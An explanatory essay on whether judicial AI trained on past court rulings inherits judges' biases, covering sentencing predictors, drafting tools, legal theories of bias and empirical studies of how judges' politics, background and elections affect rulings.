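# How Judges' Own Biases Enter AI Systems Trained on Their Rulings

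## Judicial AI and how it learns from past rulings

Judicial AI is software that predicts, recommends, drafts or makes decisions of the kind that judges and arbitrators make. Much of it learns from past decisions by human judges. Those decisions depend on the law and the facts, but also to some extent on the judge, so software that learns to imitate them may pick up the judges' biases along with the law. Some legal scholars think this problem can't be fully solved, while others have proposed using the same kind of software to remedy bias among judges.

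### A sentencing recommender, step by step

To advise a court on sentencing, developers can train a program on thousands of past sentences and have it recommend one for the next defendant. In *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a predictor that could do this for intentional injury, a crime in Chinese law. They started with about 97,000 published judgments from 2019 to 2024, roughly 90% for minor injuries and the rest for serious ones.

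Each past case becomes a training example made up of input features and a label. The input features are the facts that the program may use: how many people were hurt and how badly, whether the defendant was a minor or over 75, whether they confessed, paid compensation or had a criminal record, and about thirty others. The label is the answer that the program learns to reproduce, in this case the judge's sentence in months.

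In simplified form, the model of Dai and colleagues is a single formula:

sentence = (starting point + extra for each injured victim) × (primary adjustments) × (1 + other adjustments + *e*)

The primary adjustments cover matters such as youth or having been only an accessory, and the other adjustments cover matters such as confession. Each adjustment has a weight, which the program learns from old cases. It predicts a sentence for a case, compares it with the one the judge gave, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this across the whole collection many times. If defendants who confessed got sentences about a tenth shorter than otherwise similar defendants (an invented figure), the weight for confession settles near −0.1. The formula follows the order of steps in the Chinese sentencing guidelines, and the program limits its predictions to the statutory range (six months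 to three years for minor injury, three to ten years for serious injury). Within that range, the predictions depend on weights learned from past rulings, because nobody specifies how much a confession should reduce a sentence.

The term *e* stands for the combined influence of factors that the law does not explicitly mention. Dai and colleagues call it a "bias term" in the statistical sense of an added quantity, which does not imply prejudice. Earlier versions of the model used one fixed number for *e*, whereas theirs uses a small neural network to calculate it for each case. Their model's accuracy was 86.7% on minor cases and 95.3% on serious ones, compared with 80.7% and 90.6% for a version with the fixed number. The two versions also differ in their training procedure, so the network may not account for all of the improvement. A term like this can absorb any influence on sentencing that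 the law does not mention, such as local custom or a judge's dislike of some group, if something in its inputs correlates with that influence.

To measure accuracy, developers hold back some cases as a test set that the program never trains on. Dai and colleagues held back a fifth. They compared each prediction with the judge's actual sentence and, to allow for judicial discretion, ignored any error smaller than 20% of that sentence or two months, whichever was larger. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with judges. If judges gave one group sentences that were 15% too long, a model that copied the extra time and a model that left it out could both get full marks.

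### Four kinds of system

Not all court software learns from rulings. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) distinguishes rule-based systems, which apply rules programmers wrote in advance, from probabilistic systems, which rely on statistical patterns in data. Past rulings can directly shape probabilistic systems, and four kinds of these systems are relevant here.

The simplest judicial AI systems are models trained to predict a case's outcome from a description of the case, a task called judgment prediction. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The inputs were a short summary of the facts and a phrase naming the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and the label was win, loss or other. A language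 model extracted the training labels from the tribunal's written decisions, while a human expert labeled the 1,128 test claims.

Most models said to predict rulings sort past ones rather than forecast future ones. Watson and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have access to the papers that existed before the decision, so they train on descriptions taken from the judgment, which the judge wrote knowing the result. Watson and colleagues trained a model on only the 4% of phrases that seemed to give the outcome away, and it beat doctoral students in employment law who had the same summaries. When they instead removed those phrases and retrained, performance barely fell, so the models could also find useful signal elsewhere in the text.

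Sentencing recommenders can use the same methods to advise judges. A statement about what judges usually do then becomes a suggestion about what a judge should do in a particular case, even if the model stays the same. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) describes a model whose predictions were off by 11.75 months on average. The model was too limited for use in practice, but the paper suggests that such a tool could help judges check their sentences for consistency.

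General language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on judgments along with a great deal of other text. They acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. Its legal part draws on a collection of 40 million pages of US court decisions and another of 900,000 cases, and the rest includes patents, computer code, chat logs and recipes. Pretraining needs no separate labels because the next word serves as the label. When the text is a judgment, the model learns to predict what the judge wrote next. It also learns from all the other text, so if a general model leans one way in legal cases, judges are only one possible source of that lean.

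Drafting tools start from a general language model and specialize it through fine-tuning, retrieval or both. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of one task. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, but when a new case arrives, the program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese test of drafting, uses both. It pairs the facts of 2,505 criminal cases with the full judgments, 2,004 for training and 501 for testing, and supplies another 103,251 past judgments and 55,348 articles of law for retrieval. Past rulings can thus reach a drafting tool in the pretraining text, as the answers in fine-tuning, and as documents retrieved for the case at hand.

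Two law-trained annotators read each judgment, and the developers used it as a model answer only if both approved of its reasoning and citations and found its sentence reasonable. This should catch occasional bad rulings, but it is less likely to catch a bias that the annotators share, or one so slight that it shows only across hundreds of cases.

A more recent system ties the tool even more closely to the original judge. In *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on the same judgments, then had it write 16 drafts for each case. A formula scored the drafts, and training pushed the model toward the better-scoring ones. Sixty percent of the score came from agreement with the original judgment, which the paper calls the "ground truth", on charges, statutes, prison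 term and fine. If the judge gave 16 months and the draft gives 12, the draft earns three quarters of the mark for the prison term, regardless of how good the reasons for leniency are.

Training on judgments made the smaller of the two base models sound much more like the judges, but its prison terms moved only slightly closer to theirs. Its average score for prison terms was 0.61 before any training on judgments, 0.64 after fine-tuning and 0.66 for the full system. Its scores for word overlap with the judge's own statement of the result were 0.30, 0.58 and 0.66 at the same stages.

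### Risk scores learn from something else

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) often comes up in debates about biased judicial AI. Many US jurisdictions use it to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again. Unlike the systems above, COMPAS takes its label from what later happens to the defendant rather than from a judge's ruling. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) describes a scale that predicts rearrest for any felony or misdemeanor over two years. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines the violence scale as the likelihood of arrest for a violent felony within three years.

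Outsiders know little about how the vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), built its COMPAS scores, though Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that the company developed its pretrial scale on a sample of 2,831 felony defendants. Scores based on arrests can be unfair because arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. But a model trained on arrests does not learn to copy judges, so the long dispute over COMPAS and race provides little evidence about whether models inherit bias from rulings.

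### How far judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026). In December 2025 they wrote to a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Linna says that, to the team's knowledge, this is the first study of federal judges' AI use to be based on a random sample (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

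The judges most often used AI for legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 4.5% (five judges) used it to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two judges) used it to make them. Because these numbers are small and the survey's overall margin of error is up to nine percentage points, the safe reading is that using AI for decisions was rare. Judges keen on AI may also have been more likely to respond, or less willing to admit to using it. The twelve products listed in the survey were all general chatbots or legal research assistants, and none was a sentencing recommender.

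Use has probably grown since. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. None of these uses decides a case, but the line between assisting a judge and deciding a case is less firm than the survey's categories suggest. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues of using AI on broad questions "to help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent". A tool that chooses which precedents a judge reads has some influence on the ruling, even if the judge alone decides it. China goes further, according to the legal analysis *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, with software that has begun to recommend judgments in summary proceedings.

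### The argument in five premises

The case against training judicial AI on rulings has five premises.

1. Rulings depend partly on who judges.
2. Part of that dependence is bias, as opposed to legitimate disagreement about what the law requires.
3. A model trained on rulings learns the bias together with the law.
4. The bias survives attempts to remove it.
5. Testing the model against human rulings does not reveal the bias, because the rulings contain it too.

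If all five hold, a court could adopt a biased system that had passed every test of accuracy.

*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that judges' biases show in their judgments, that AI trained on those judgments can reproduce those biases, and that safeguards can limit the resulting bias but never eliminate it. However, the article reports no experiments of its own, and experiments are needed to establish the claim about what training does.

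*Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn, 2020) describes a model trained on French divorce rulings to predict whether a court would grant alimony and how much. The court that heard the case was the most important variable for predicting whether alimony would be granted, with an importance score of 107. The sum requested came second, with 34. The law is the same throughout France, so this seems to support the first premise, although courts in different regions also see different couples. The researchers wanted to exclude extra-legal factors, meaning anything that affects a ruling although the law gives it no weight, so they removed the court variable. The model still matched the courts' decisions to grant or refuse alimony 99.89% of the time.

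They took this to show that the model didn't need the court's identity. That is fair, but it doesn't settle the fourth premise. The remaining variables, such as incomes and the sums the spouses asked for, may differ between court districts and so carry some of the deleted information. A high rate of agreement with the original rulings can't show whether they carry it, which is the difficulty the fifth premise describes.

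One can reject any one of the premises while accepting others. Someone who thinks that legal rules settle nearly every case will reject the first. The second may be denied even by someone who grants that judges differ, if they attribute the differences to vague statutes that honest people read in different ways. The third is doubtful if judges' biases point in different directions, since a model trained on many judges might then average them out.

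The argument for handing decisions to AI, as Peluso Lopes reconstructs it, also starts from the premise that judges are biased. Their real reasons are hidden anyway, the argument goes, so software that treats like cases alike would be an improvement. Peluso Lopes rejects this, largely because litigants also care about being heard and about getting reasons from someone they can trust. If the software is to learn from those same judges, supporters also have to show that the bias doesn't get into the model, or that someone can remove it.

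## What counts as bias in a judge

The case against training AI on rulings depends on the claim that some differences between judges are bias rather than legitimate disagreement. Testing that claim requires a definition of bias that distinguishes it from the other reasons two judges might give the same burglar different sentences.

Legal definitions usually start from the judge's state of mind. The *Commentary on the Bangalore Principles* (2014), which explains an international code of judicial conduct, describes bias as a leaning toward one side or result that keeps the judge from being fully open to persuasion. It adds that a judge's personal values, philosophy or beliefs about the law may not amount to bias. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved the word for attitudes that are "wrongful or inappropriate" because they are undeserved, rest on knowledge the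 judge shouldn't have, or are excessive. The Court noted that nobody would call world opinion biased against Hitler, and a judge who thinks badly of a defendant after hearing the evidence isn't necessarily biased either.

A judge is biased when their rulings are consistently pushed in one direction by a factor outside the law, or by a relevant factor that they weigh far more heavily than the law allows. Noise, or random variation in rulings, is not bias because it has no consistent direction. Discretion and honest disagreement are not bias because they concern factors the law lets a judge weigh. General severity has a consistent direction, so whether it counts as bias depends on its cause.

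### A ruling as a sum

A sentence can be written as a sum of five terms:

sentence = merits + shared bias + severity + response + chance

Suppose that Judge A sentences a burglar who belongs to an ethnic minority. All the figures here are invented.

- The merits are what the law and the facts call for, say 24 months.
- The shared bias is how far judges on average depart from the merits for this kind of defendant. Say they add 3 months for minority defendants and nothing for others.
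- Severity is how far this judge's sentences lie above or below the average judge's, whoever the defendant is. Judge A is strict and adds 4 months.
- Response is what this judge adds or takes off for this kind of defendant, beyond severity and beyond what judges do on average. Judge A adds another month for minority defendants and takes one off for everyone else.
- Chance covers whatever varies from day to day, such as mood or fatigue. On a good morning it might be −2.

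The burglar gets 24 + 3 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 30 months. Now add a lenient Judge B, suppose that these two are the only judges in the court, and leave chance out:

| | Merits | Shared bias | Severity | Response | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, minority defendant | 24 | +3 | +4 | +1 | 32 |
| Judge A, majority defendant | 24 | 0 | +4 | −1 | 27 |
| Judge B, minority defendant | 24 | +3 | −4 | −1 | 22 |
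| Judge B, majority defendant | 24 | 0 | −4 | +1 | 21 |

Judge A gives minority defendants sentences 5 months longer than other defendants get, and Judge B gives them sentences 1 month longer. Judge B's minority defendant still gets a shorter sentence than the merits call for, and would have no obvious reason to complain. Most of the gap between the two judges' sentences comes from a difference in overall severity, which is unrelated to ethnicity.

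In *Noise*, written with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein name the last three terms. Differences between judges in severity are level noise, differences in how they respond to particular kinds of case are pattern noise, and variation within one judge from day to day is occasion noise. They say that pattern noise is often the largest. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) provides some support for this. It describes Henrik Sigstad's research on panels whose members voted on the same case. In up to half of the cases where members disagreed, a generally more lenient judge voted more harshly than a generally stricter one, which differences in severity alone could not produce.

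In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. For the minority defendants in the table, Judge A's error is +8 months and Judge B's is −2. The bias is the average of these errors, 3 months. Each error is 5 months from that average, so the noise is 5 months. The squared errors, 64 and 4, average 34, which equals 3² + 5².

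On this accounting, one judge's prejudice counts as noise if a colleague has the opposite prejudice. If one judge added 5 months for minority defendants and another took 5 off, the court's average error would be zero, although every minority defendant's sentence would depend on ethnicity. Posner (2008), in *Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?*, finds some comfort in such offsetting, because people planning ahead can expect an unbiased response on average. That is little help to a defendant already assigned to the judge who adds 5 months. Kahneman also uses "bias" for a psychological mechanism that people can recognize in a single decision, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. The legal sense is closer to this one, so a judge who responds to an extra-legal factor is biased even where the response counts as pattern noise across the court.

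Researchers can measure noise, the spread among decisions on the same case, without knowing the right answer. Uhl and Pickett's *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025) used a Polish exam in which 232 judicial candidates sentenced the same defendant from the same file of over 100 pages, with their careers at stake. The merits and any shared bias were the same for everyone, yet the sentences ranged from a small fine to a long prison term. Because each candidate wrote only one sentence, we can't tell whether a harsh candidate was harsh in general, disliked this kind of offender or was having a bad day.

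### Discretion and honest disagreement

The sum treats the merits as a single number, but the law often sets only a range, as Chinese law does for intentional injury. Within that range, judges can adapt the sentence to the defendant. For this reason, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a research organization that analyzes US government records, warns against treating every difference between judges as unwarranted disparity.

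Judges also learn relevant facts that never reach a dataset. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) separates the recorded facts (age, charges, criminal history) from facts that only the judge can see, such as remorse, and from noise, such as the effect of fatigue or of a defendant's demeanor. The paper is about predicting reoffending, but the same division applies to sentences. If Judge A's majority defendants showed more remorse, some of the 5-month gap would come from the merits of their cases. But judges read remorse partly from demeanor, so a prejudiced judge may sincerely see less remorse in some defendants than in others.

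Judges who agree on the facts and the sentencing range may still disagree about what prison is for. Yang (2025) writes in *Inter-Judge Disparities After Booker* that before the federal sentencing guidelines, each US federal judge was "left to apply his own notions of the purposes of sentencing", and a defendant given three years by one judge could have been given twenty by another. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback conclude that differences in sentencing philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity in that period. A judge who thinks long sentences deter crime and one who thinks they do little good can both be sincere, and each can apply the same approach to every defendant. A system can therefore treat people unequally and unjustly even if none of its judges is biased.

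### Whether the law has one right answer

How much judges can honestly disagree depends on how far legal rules settle cases. Formalism is the view that the rules settle nearly all of them. Its best-known proponent, Christopher Columbus Langdell, a nineteenth-century dean of Harvard Law School, thought that lawyers could derive correct judgments from a few basic principles, much as scientists do. For a formalist, a competent lawyer can work out the one correct outcome on the merits, and any other influence on the ruling is error. The Open University explains that if the law leaves the judge no discretion, bias seems unable to affect the ruling. Harris and Sen (2019) point out in *Bias and Judging* that bias should also be easy to detect when a judge does stray from the law.

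The legal realists replied that two judges applying the same law to the same facts often reach different results. Jerome Frank, who later became a judge, wrote in 1930 that the law may vary with the personality of the judge who hears the case. On a strong version of this view, there is no figure of 24 months apart from what judges do. The merits and shared bias then both drop out of the sum, because there is no legal standard from which all judges could depart together. A strong realist can still call the whole bench unfair, but as a moral or political criticism, not a finding of legal error.

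The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a position between these in *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature he called open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a family car. Its wording doesn't settle whether it covers an electric toy car, so the judge has to choose. On Hart's account, a judge who exempts a friend's car has departed from the law, while two judges who disagree about the toy may both be acting lawfully. In doubtful cases, bias lies in the reason for the choice. A judge who bans the toy because of the owner's religion is biased, even though the rule can be read to ban it.

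Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart at Oxford, denied that judges have this freedom. He argued that law contains principles as well as rules, and that even a hard case has a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify existing law. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

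If Dworkin is right, each case has one right answer, though nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction what it is. Calling a judge biased then always has a meaning, but there is often no agreed measurement of the bias. Dworkin's method also requires judges to use their own convictions about justice, because they have to decide which principles best justify the law. A judge who relies on those convictions may get the answer wrong, but isn't biased just for relying on them.

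### Harris and Sen's argument, and a reply

Harris and Sen review decades of research in which a judge's ideology or party, and to a lesser extent race and gender, helps predict rulings. They argue that this does not make the judges biased, because social scientists usually define bias as a systematic departure from an expected value, and applying law to facts rarely provides one. If female judges side with plaintiffs in sex discrimination cases more often than male judges do, the women may be too generous, the men may be too strict, or both may be within the law. Most studies use white male judges as the baseline, which assumes that white men are the unbiased ones.

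Posner uses "bias" more freely than Harris and Sen do. He assumes an impartial outcome and reasons that if Republican and Democratic judges vote differently when other variables are controlled for, political bias must be affecting one or both groups. That follows if only one outcome is impartial, but if the law permits a range of outcomes, as Hart thought it sometimes does, both groups may be within it. Harris and Sen's usage is safer here, because a difference between the groups can't by itself show that either is outside that range.

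They propose asking who sits on the courts as a whole, much as Americans expect members of Congress from varied backgrounds to have different preferences. The comparison is weaker for trial courts, where a defendant usually has one judge. Members of Congress vote together, so their leanings can offset one another within a single decision.

The argument also doesn't apply to grounds that the law forbids outright. Even if nobody knows whether a burglary deserves 20 months or 28, equal treatment requires the sentence to be the same whatever the defendant's race. In the table, Judge A gave the minority defendant 32 months and the otherwise identical majority defendant 27. The merits and Judge A's severity are the same in both cases, so they cancel out when one sentence is subtracted from the other. The remaining 5 months consist of 3 from the shared bias and 2 from Judge A's own response. The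 law requires this difference to be zero, even though it may not fix the sentence itself.

This reply doesn't depend on whether hard cases have right answers, and it is compatible with most of what Harris and Sen argue. They mainly defend differences associated with the judge's race, gender or politics, whereas the reply concerns the defendant's race. Some of the research they review does compare defendants. For example, Welch and colleagues (1988) found that white judges were more lenient toward white defendants than toward black ones, while black judges treated both alike. For such comparisons, the law does supply an expected value.

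Real defendants never differ only in race, however, so unrecorded facts can create a gap between groups or hide one. Comparing defendants also can't reveal a bias that all judges share and apply to everyone. If every judge gave every burglar six months too many, comparing burglars with similar cases would not show the extra time.

### Hard examples

A judge who is lenient to everyone has a large negative severity term and no response to any group. The leniency is discretion if it comes from doubting that prison does much good and the sentences stay within the statutory range. It is bias against a party if the judge distrusts prosecutors and discounts sound evidence because they presented it. A policy applied to everyone can still be grounds for disqualification. The *Commentary on the Bangalore Principles* says that judges who announce that they will imprison everyone convicted of a certain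 offense usually give defendants grounds to disqualify them, and a promise never to imprison anyone would seem open to the same objection.

A judge who usually awards custody to mothers is not necessarily biased. If the law asks who has been caring for the child, and in most families that was the mother, an impartial judge will mostly choose mothers. But if fathers lose even when they did the caring, the judge is probably treating sex as a reason, which a sex-neutral statute forbids. Whether favoring mothers counts as bias therefore depends on the law in force. Many American courts once followed the tender years doctrine, a presumption that young children belong with their mothers, and judges who applied it were following the law, however unfair the law was. If nearly all judges kept applying the presumption after a legislature had abolished it, they would share a bias that comparing them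 with one another could not reveal.

Two judges with opposed theories of interpretation can arrive at prison terms decades apart without either being biased. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant tried to trade a gun for cocaine, and a statute required 30 extra years for anyone who "uses" that type of gun in a drug crime. Most of the justices held that trading a gun counts as using it. Justice Antonin Scalia, who favored the ordinary meaning of words, dissented, arguing that using a gun normally means using it as a weapon.

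Scalia later explained why such disagreement isn't bias, in the Court's opinion in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002). A party who argues against the judge's view of the law will probably lose, but so would anyone else who made that argument. Impartiality in its traditional sense means applying the law to every party in the same way. An impartial judge can still have preconceptions about the law, and the opinion considered it virtually impossible, and hardly desirable, to find a judge who had none. A judge who reads statutes literally only when that hurts a disliked group would not be impartial in this sense, whatever theory the judge professes.

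Sympathy is more difficult because the law sometimes allows it. Sentencing rules often let judges consider illness or dependent children, so a judge moved by these may be responding to the merits. In a dispute over an unpaid invoice, one side's poverty usually has no legal weight, and a judge who rules for the poorer side out of pity is biased, even if the motive is decent. Sympathy can also be excessive where it is allowed, which was one of the grounds in *Liteky*. It helps to ask whether the judge would take as many months off the sentence of a less likable person with the same illness.

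A judge who adds six months to every sentence to please voters treats all defendants alike, so the whole effect counts as severity. It is still bias, because a judge's chances of reelection are not a lawful reason for a longer sentence. Minnesota's constitution has provided for elected judges since 1858, and in *White* the Court struck down a state rule that barred candidates from announcing their views on disputed issues. Voters may therefore choose a judge for her strict views on sentencing, and if she applies those views within the law, she is no more biased than an appointed judge who shares them. She is biased if she gives a sentence she thinks is wrong in order to keep her seat.

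### Worldview, background and agenda

The judge who wants to keep her seat has an agenda, which is an aim other than deciding the case correctly. Wanting to advance a political cause or help a friend is also an agenda. Posner calls the political kind explicit bias, where the judge knows that the result is legally wrong and wants it anyway. An agenda that changes the ruling is bias under almost any theory of law, except perhaps an extreme legal realism under which no result could be legally wrong.

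A judge's worldview consists of general beliefs about how people and society work, and about what matters. Posner imagines one judge who finds it obvious that the death penalty deters crime and another who finds the opposite obvious. If legal doctrine requires them to consider how useful the punishment is, the first will be more willing to uphold it. Posner calls this implicit bias, but under the definition above it often isn't bias, because the doctrine calls for such beliefs. It becomes bias when a judge uses a belief about a group in place of evidence about a person, for example by assuming that young men from a certain district lie.

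A judge's background is their life experience and the groups they belong to. Everyone has a background, so having one can't itself be a bias, but it can shape a judge's worldview and agenda. Harris and Sen describe several theories of how this might work. For example, experience may give a judge knowledge that colleagues lack, which could improve rulings, or a judge may want to advance the interests of a group, which is closer to an agenda. Background also includes experience on the job. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, found that judges exposed to Hindu-Muslim riots in their first five years of service became more likely to acquit defendants of their own religion, but not if they had worked alongside colleagues of other religions in those years.

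These sources are hard to tell apart from the outside. In a training exercise from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2023), a former politician known for radical views on abortion has become a judge, and the court assigns her the trial of a doctor accused of performing illegal abortions. She may hold her views and still decide on the evidence, or she may want to continue her campaign from the bench, and a conviction could look the same in either case. Large samples don't necessarily solve the problem, since the voting studies Posner discusses do not distinguish explicit from implicit bias.

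## Evidence that a judge's worldview, background and agenda change rulings

A judge who gives longer sentences than a colleague may be harsher, or may get more serious cases. Comparing their records can't separate these explanations unless both judges receive the same mix of cases. Many courts make that likely by assigning cases at random, and researchers have used this to measure how judges' politics, background and career incentives affect real rulings.

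### What random assignment can show

The federal trial court in Minnesota uses a virtual deck of cards, each bearing a judge's name, and draws one for each new case. Over enough draws, every judge gets about the same share of violent offenders, weak prosecutions and remorseful defendants. The same is true of case features nobody recorded. If one judge's sentences are longer on average, the difference comes from the judge and is called a judge effect.

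Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, checked whether US federal trial courts assign civil cases at random. They grouped cases by type, judge and decade, and only 0.7% of the 18,355 groups departed from what chance would produce. Their test would miss a clerk who steered the weaker claims of each type to one judge, but the result suggests that large-scale sorting is unlikely.

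The method compares judges with one another, so it can't show which judge is right. In the invented court of the previous section, Judge A sentenced minority defendants to 5 months more than other defendants, and Judge B sentenced them to 1 month more. Random assignment would let a researcher attribute the 4-month difference between these gaps to the judges, but not determine which judge was closer to the law.

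The method also misses bias that the judges share. The judges in that court added an average of 3 months for minority defendants, which cancels out when a researcher subtracts one judge's gap from the other's. The court's records would still show the average 3-month gap, but in a real court that gap could reflect differences between the two groups' cases, because ethnicity is not randomly assigned.

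### Political worldview

*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2019) is the largest study of politics and sentencing in US federal courts. Cohen and Yang linked over 500,000 defendants sentenced between 1999 and 2015 to about 1,400 judges, and used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's politics. The gap in sentence length between Black and similar non-Black defendants was 3.0 months larger under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees, a difference equal to 65% of the baseline racial gap. Republican appointees were also relatively lenient toward women, by 2.0 months.

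The 3.0 months is a difference between two gaps, like the 4 months in the invented court. It may somewhat overstate the judges' own influence, because courts assign cases at random only among their own judges, and Republican appointees may be more common in places where racial gaps are larger anyway. When Cohen and Yang allowed the racial gap to differ by court, the difference between the parties' appointees fell to 1.8 months. Prosecutors may contribute too, because their choice of charges can trigger a mandatory minimum sentence, but Cohen and Yang calculate that this explains at most 0.65 months of the 3.0.

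If judges' own views cause the difference, it should grow when judges have more freedom. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding in *United States v. Booker*. Over the next few years, the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees' racial sentencing gaps doubled to 4.7 months. The change came from Democratic appointees, who reduced Black defendants' sentences relative to those of other defendants. They may have been correcting an injustice the guidelines had forced on them, or become too lenient. Cohen and Yang warn that their results can't show whether either group's sentences are right.

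Hispanic defendants received sentences about 8 months longer than those of similar non-Hispanic white defendants, and the gap was nearly the same under both parties' appointees. Differences between the cases may explain some or all of it. But if part of it is bias, both parties' appointees share that bias, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

Party is a crude measure of worldview, because Republican and Democratic appointees differ in many other ways. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, instead followed individual judges before and after they took an intensive two-week economics course. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran the course from 1976 to 1998, with all expenses paid at a beachside hotel. Business and conservative foundations funded it, and the lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40%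 of federal judges had attended. The organizers admitted judges of both parties on a first-come, first-served basis, so they did not handpick those who already agreed with them.

After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and were about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs and a statistically insignificant 4 points for drug crimes. This fits what the judges were hearing, because law and economics emphasized deterring crime through punishment, but some of its leading figures, including Friedman, wanted to legalize drugs.

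The finding about agencies is less certain than the one about prison. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes on agencies had begun to shift before they took the course, so some may have enrolled because their views were already changing. The prison rate was flat beforehand and rose in the year they attended, although the increase was no longer statistically significant by the third year. Someone who thinks judges only apply the law, or only follow their party, would not expect a two-week course to change rulings. The study supports the claim that rulings depend on who the judge is, but it does not support the claim that this dependence is bias, because sentencing law lets judges consider deterrence.

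### Sex, race and earlier career

A judge's sex makes little difference in most cases. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) report that female judges are not clearly more or less likely than male judges to convict or to favor plaintiffs. Differences appear mainly in cases where sex is itself an issue. For example, Peresie (2005) found that female plaintiffs in sex discrimination appeals won more often when the three-judge panel included a woman than when it was all male, even though two men can outvote one woman.

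Glynn and Sen (2015) found that in cases involving gender, judges with at least one daughter were 7% more likely to vote for the female plaintiff than judges with no daughters. Because parents rarely choose a child's sex, this is better evidence that personal background affects rulings than a comparison of male and female judges, who may also differ in training, politics and much else.

Race also seems to matter most in cases about race. In one set of racial harassment cases that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, plaintiffs won 42.2% of the time before Black judges, 20.6% before white judges and 15.6% before Hispanic judges. As with the party results, we can't tell from these numbers which judges were right, a point Harris and Sen make about such comparisons generally. The litigants may also have argued their cases differently depending on the judge. If so, the difference would still depend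 on who the judge was, but not entirely on how the judge thinks.

The evidence on judges' race and ordinary sentencing is mixed. A Pennsylvania study found that Black judges were more likely than white judges to imprison offenders, while a Michigan study found the opposite, and neither found a difference in sentence length. Abrams and colleagues (2012) tested whether the gap between Black and white defendants varies from judge to judge. In Cook County, Illinois, where courts assigned cases at random, some judges had a much larger gap than others. Differences between Black and white defendants' cases can't explain this alone, since random assignment should make those differences similar for every judge.

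A judge's colleagues may also affect rulings. Allison Harris studied 431,000 felony cases in Cook County from 1995 to 2013 and found that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants shrank as the court gained Black judges. According to Chapa's summary of the research, *Diversity and Felony Convictions*, white judges in particular became more lenient toward Black defendants. Other changes in the county over those years could have contributed, but Harris found similar results in Harris County, Texas.

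Earlier careers have less predictable effects. A former prosecutor may trust prosecutors, or may know their weak arguments too well to be impressed. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe the evidence from lower courts as mixed. Cohen and Yang found that experience as a prosecutor did not explain the difference between the political parties' appointees.

*How social identity and social diversity affect judging* (Epstein and Knight, 2022) reviews research on judges' sex, race, religion and nationality, and concludes that many of the results are consistent with in-group bias, the tendency to favor members of one's own group. Epstein and Knight stress that the results do not prove this explanation, because most of the researchers tested whether judges differ, not whether they favor their own group. Shayo and Zussman did test for favoritism, in Israeli small claims courts, which assign cases at random.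 They found that Jewish judges favored Jewish litigants and Arab judges favored Arab litigants, and that the bias grew stronger after terrorist attacks.

### Elections and promotion

Research on judges' agendas often relies on election timing instead of random assignment. If a judge's election date is fixed years in advance, the defendants whose cases come up just before it should be much like those whose cases come up just after. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013, *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*) found that Washington State judges' sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of their election cycle than at the beginning. Huber and Gordon (2004, *Accountability and Coercion*) had found the same pattern in Pennsylvania.

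These results are easier to interpret than differences between parties, because the judge stays the same and an approaching election is not a legal reason to change a sentence. We still can't tell whether the longer or the shorter sentence is closer to what the case merits.

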